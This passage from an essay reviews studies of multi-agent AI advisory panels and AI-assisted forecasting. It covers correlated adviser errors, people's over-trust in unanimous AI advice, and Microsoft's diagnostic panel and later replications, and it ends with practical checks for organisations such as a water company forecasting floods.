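If five subagents all say that a flood is unlikely, the company may feel that it has five opinions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, a unanimous panel is right with probability

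1 / [1 + (q/p)^K]

If five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right 98.6% of the time when they all agree. But if all five repeat one adviser's answer on a random half of the questions, a unanimous panel is right only 74% of the time. The panel is also unanimous on 59% of questions instead of 17%, so decision-makers would see agreement more often even though it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

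Good independent advisers should disagree fairly often. If 20 such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent on 61% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". Such a deficit is evidence of shared errors only after accounting for how easy the questions were and how much the advisers differ in accuracy. Still, very rare splits on hard questions are a reason to suspect shared errors.

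A recorded debate can give false assurance even though the advocates disagree. If both advocates work from a summary that omits a broken dam gate, neither can bring it up. The judge's forecast will still appear to have survived a challenge, and someone who reads ten pages of argument may assume that a problem like the broken gate would have come up.

### Do people trust panels too much?

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an experiment with 348 crowdworkers, who made predictions, read advice from one or more AI advisers and then made a final choice. The advisers were simple statistical models that were each right on 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. About 30 people did each task with three advisers. The table shows how often people who had started with the right answer kept it when most of the advisers were wrong:

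| Task | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wants a second date | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advice also persuaded more people to give up wrong answers, but the benefit was small. When people had first disagreed with most of the advisers, their final answers were right 53–57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47–51% after divided advice.

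The reoffending task, which used profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, is the closest of these to a public-policy decision. Adding advisers did not significantly improve accuracy on this task, but people's final answers matched the panel's majority more often with five advisers (85%) than with one (80%). The result shows how a panel might influence a court, but the participants were not judges and the advisers did not debate, so it does not show whether a role-split system would assess defendants well.

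*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar effect among quiz teams that consulted two AIs. Overall, the AIs talked teams out of a right answer 1.7% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, this happened more than 10% of the time.

Watching agents converge on one view may also persuade people. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In a second, one agent opposed the participant and the other two agreed with them. The third condition began the same way, but the two supporting agents switched to the opposing side one after the other.

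On the factual claims, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and quickly raised their confidence. By the end, people who had watched the agents change sides were also more confident than those who had faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information hasn't changed. They didn't measure accuracy, so some of that confidence may have been justified. An earlier experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), also found that groups of agents shifted opinions more than a single agent did, and participants reported pressure to conform.

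Showing people more of the system's workings may not help them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested richer displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The displays led people to follow correct advice more often but didn't make them detectably better at overriding wrong advice. That experiment split the AI's advice by type of input, so a transcript of opposing arguments could have a different effect.

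### What happens when people forecast with AI?

An AI assistant can make people better forecasters. In *AI-augmented predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues studied 991 people and found that an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Current models forecast much better than GPT-4 Turbo did.

A group's average forecast can get worse even as each member's forecasts improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people make independent errors of about 20 points, so their average typically misses by 6.3 points. They then all start using the same AI assistant, which cuts each person's error to 15 points but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. Their average now typically misses by 11.1 points. An organization that consults ten analysts who have all used the same AI could be in this position without knowing it.

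Spiro had found highly correlated errors among three models and looked for signs that those errors had entered human forecasts. One study used 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts.

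The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but people simply following the news would also have moved that way whenever the models were right. After adjusting for movement toward the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

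The timing makes this result even less informative. In early 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only two months. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 from newer models, so anyone who copied ChatGPT that winter was copying a different model.

Spiro's other study compared the crowd's average error with the models' across five subjects. The two were strongly correlated before ChatGPT (r = 0.87) but not afterward (r = −0.28). Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but a correlation across five subjects is very weak evidence, and the change was far from significant (p = 0.92).

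The way Spiro measured error could also have produced this pattern. If unusually few events happened in one subject, both the crowd and the models would appear to have overestimated the probabilities in that subject. Spiro gives a single average model error for each subject, and about three-quarters of the questions resolved before ChatGPT was released. If that average covers all the questions, the models were scored mostly on the same outcomes as the earlier crowd. We would then expect the models' errors to correlate more with the earlier crowd's errors than with the later crowd's, whether or not anyone's biases had changed.

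People seem to learn to ignore a bad adviser only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. A company that forecasts floods rarely gets such feedback, and sometimes gets it only after a flood has caused damage.

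### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Medicine provides a well-documented example of a system with an adversarial role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

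The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short description of the patient and had to ask for everything else. These are the results with OpenAI's o3:

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Medical costs per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

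One panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panel also reduced costs by 40%, which was statistically significant. Other models gained more from the panel, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

The model alone had only a very short prompt, however, so better instructions could account for some of the panel's gains. Nori and colleagues also don't report results for an ensemble of independent o3 runs or for a panel without Dr. Challenger. After reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, they credit Dr. Challenger and the doctor who tracks diagnoses with making the panel more willing to change course. But in their main example, a patient who had drunk hand sanitizer, the doctor tracking diagnoses, not Dr. Challenger, first raised the possibility of poisoning.

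The researchers measured the panel's accuracy and cost but not its calibration, which is a serious omission because the panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. All the patients were ill, so the study also couldn't measure false alarms. A challenger that keeps suggesting rare diseases may do well on cases chosen for their difficulty but cause needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

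*The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's announcement, calls the system a "virtual panel of physicians", but in the paper's main tests a single model played every doctor. The announcement also says that orchestrating "multiple language models" will be critical in medicine, so a reader could easily think that several models were checking one another.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, tested the panel again with three other models, on 200 cases based on medical exams and 200 based on real hospital records. The table shows the share of cases with a successful diagnosis:

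| Model | Exam cases, alone | Exam cases, panel | Hospital cases, alone | Hospital cases, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 75.0% | 56.8% | 45.0% |
| Kimi-k2 | 66.8% | 64.0% | 54.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |

On the hospital cases, the panel made all three models worse and raised the rate of harmful diagnoses. With DeepSeek-V3, it also doubled the cost of tests. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and their models may have been too weak to follow the panel's complicated instructions. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that Microsoft's gains will carry over to ordinary hospital patients.

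It is possible to test a medical system's confidence. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) used an agent's stated confidence to decide which diagnoses a clinician should review. Across 546 admissions, the agent made only four wrong diagnoses with at least 70% confidence. Each error came from a single imaging report, which had raised the agent's confidence from 23–47% to 72–85%. When the agent repeated the diagnoses without those reports, it got three of the four right.

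### Using a role-split forecast

Decision-makers should write down their own forecast, and the probability at which they would act, before they see the system's answer. If they later change their forecast, the written record makes the change visible, so they can ask which fact justified it. It won't stop them from deferring to the system. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment had already given an answer, and most still gave up a correct answer when all three advisers opposed it. The system should also save each subagent's first forecast, as structured elicitation does with human experts, so that a minority view abandoned in debate isn't lost.

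The subagents should have different evidence and, if possible, different models of similar quality. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, groups of different models improved after deliberation, while groups of copies of one model did not. InfoDelphi's agents with private documents beat an average of five independent runs. Adding much weaker forecasters can cancel the benefit, as Metaculus found with its team of 274 bots. The four medical errors suggest another easy check, repeating the forecast without the most influential document. If removing it lowers the probability of a flood from 8% to 2%, someone should read that document closely.

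A report to the decision-maker should show how much the independent runs disagreed and what each of them had read. Disagreement between two agents assigned to argue opposite sides can't replace this, because the designer created it. Lee and Lee recommend showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, which would help people discount agreement that comes from a single news story. A vote count alone is less useful. When five advisers split three to two in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

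Organizations should score and recalibrate the whole system, including its judge, on resolved questions. Recalibration improved the scores of Metaculus's bots, and the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that people also need the feedback to know how much to trust an adviser. The questions should include plenty of events whose probabilities are near the point where the decision changes. If floods are too rare, the water company can score forecasts of a more common event, such as the river reaching its first warning level. Success on those forecasts doesn't prove that the system can predict floods, but repeated failure would be a good reason not to use it.

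Finally, an independent ensemble should run alongside the role-split system. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment, an ensemble cost less than half as much as a debate, and the two methods' forecasts on the oil-price question differed by 46 points. One case can't show which method is better, but a gap that large is worth investigating before anyone acts on either forecast.

If the ensemble puts the chance of a flood at 2% and the role-split system puts it at 7%, the company should look for the reason for the difference. A new, checkable fact, such as a broken gate, justifies following the higher forecast. If the 7% is only the judge's compromise between two forceful arguments, the ensemble's forecast is the better guide.

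If both forecasts are 2%, the water company has learned less than it might think. Astral Codex Ten compared two companies' systems on the respiratory-infection question and got 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Such a comparison can expose a gross error in one system's forecast, but it can't rule out that all the forecasters missed the same fact. Before relying on a low forecast, the water company should also consult the people who inspect the dam.
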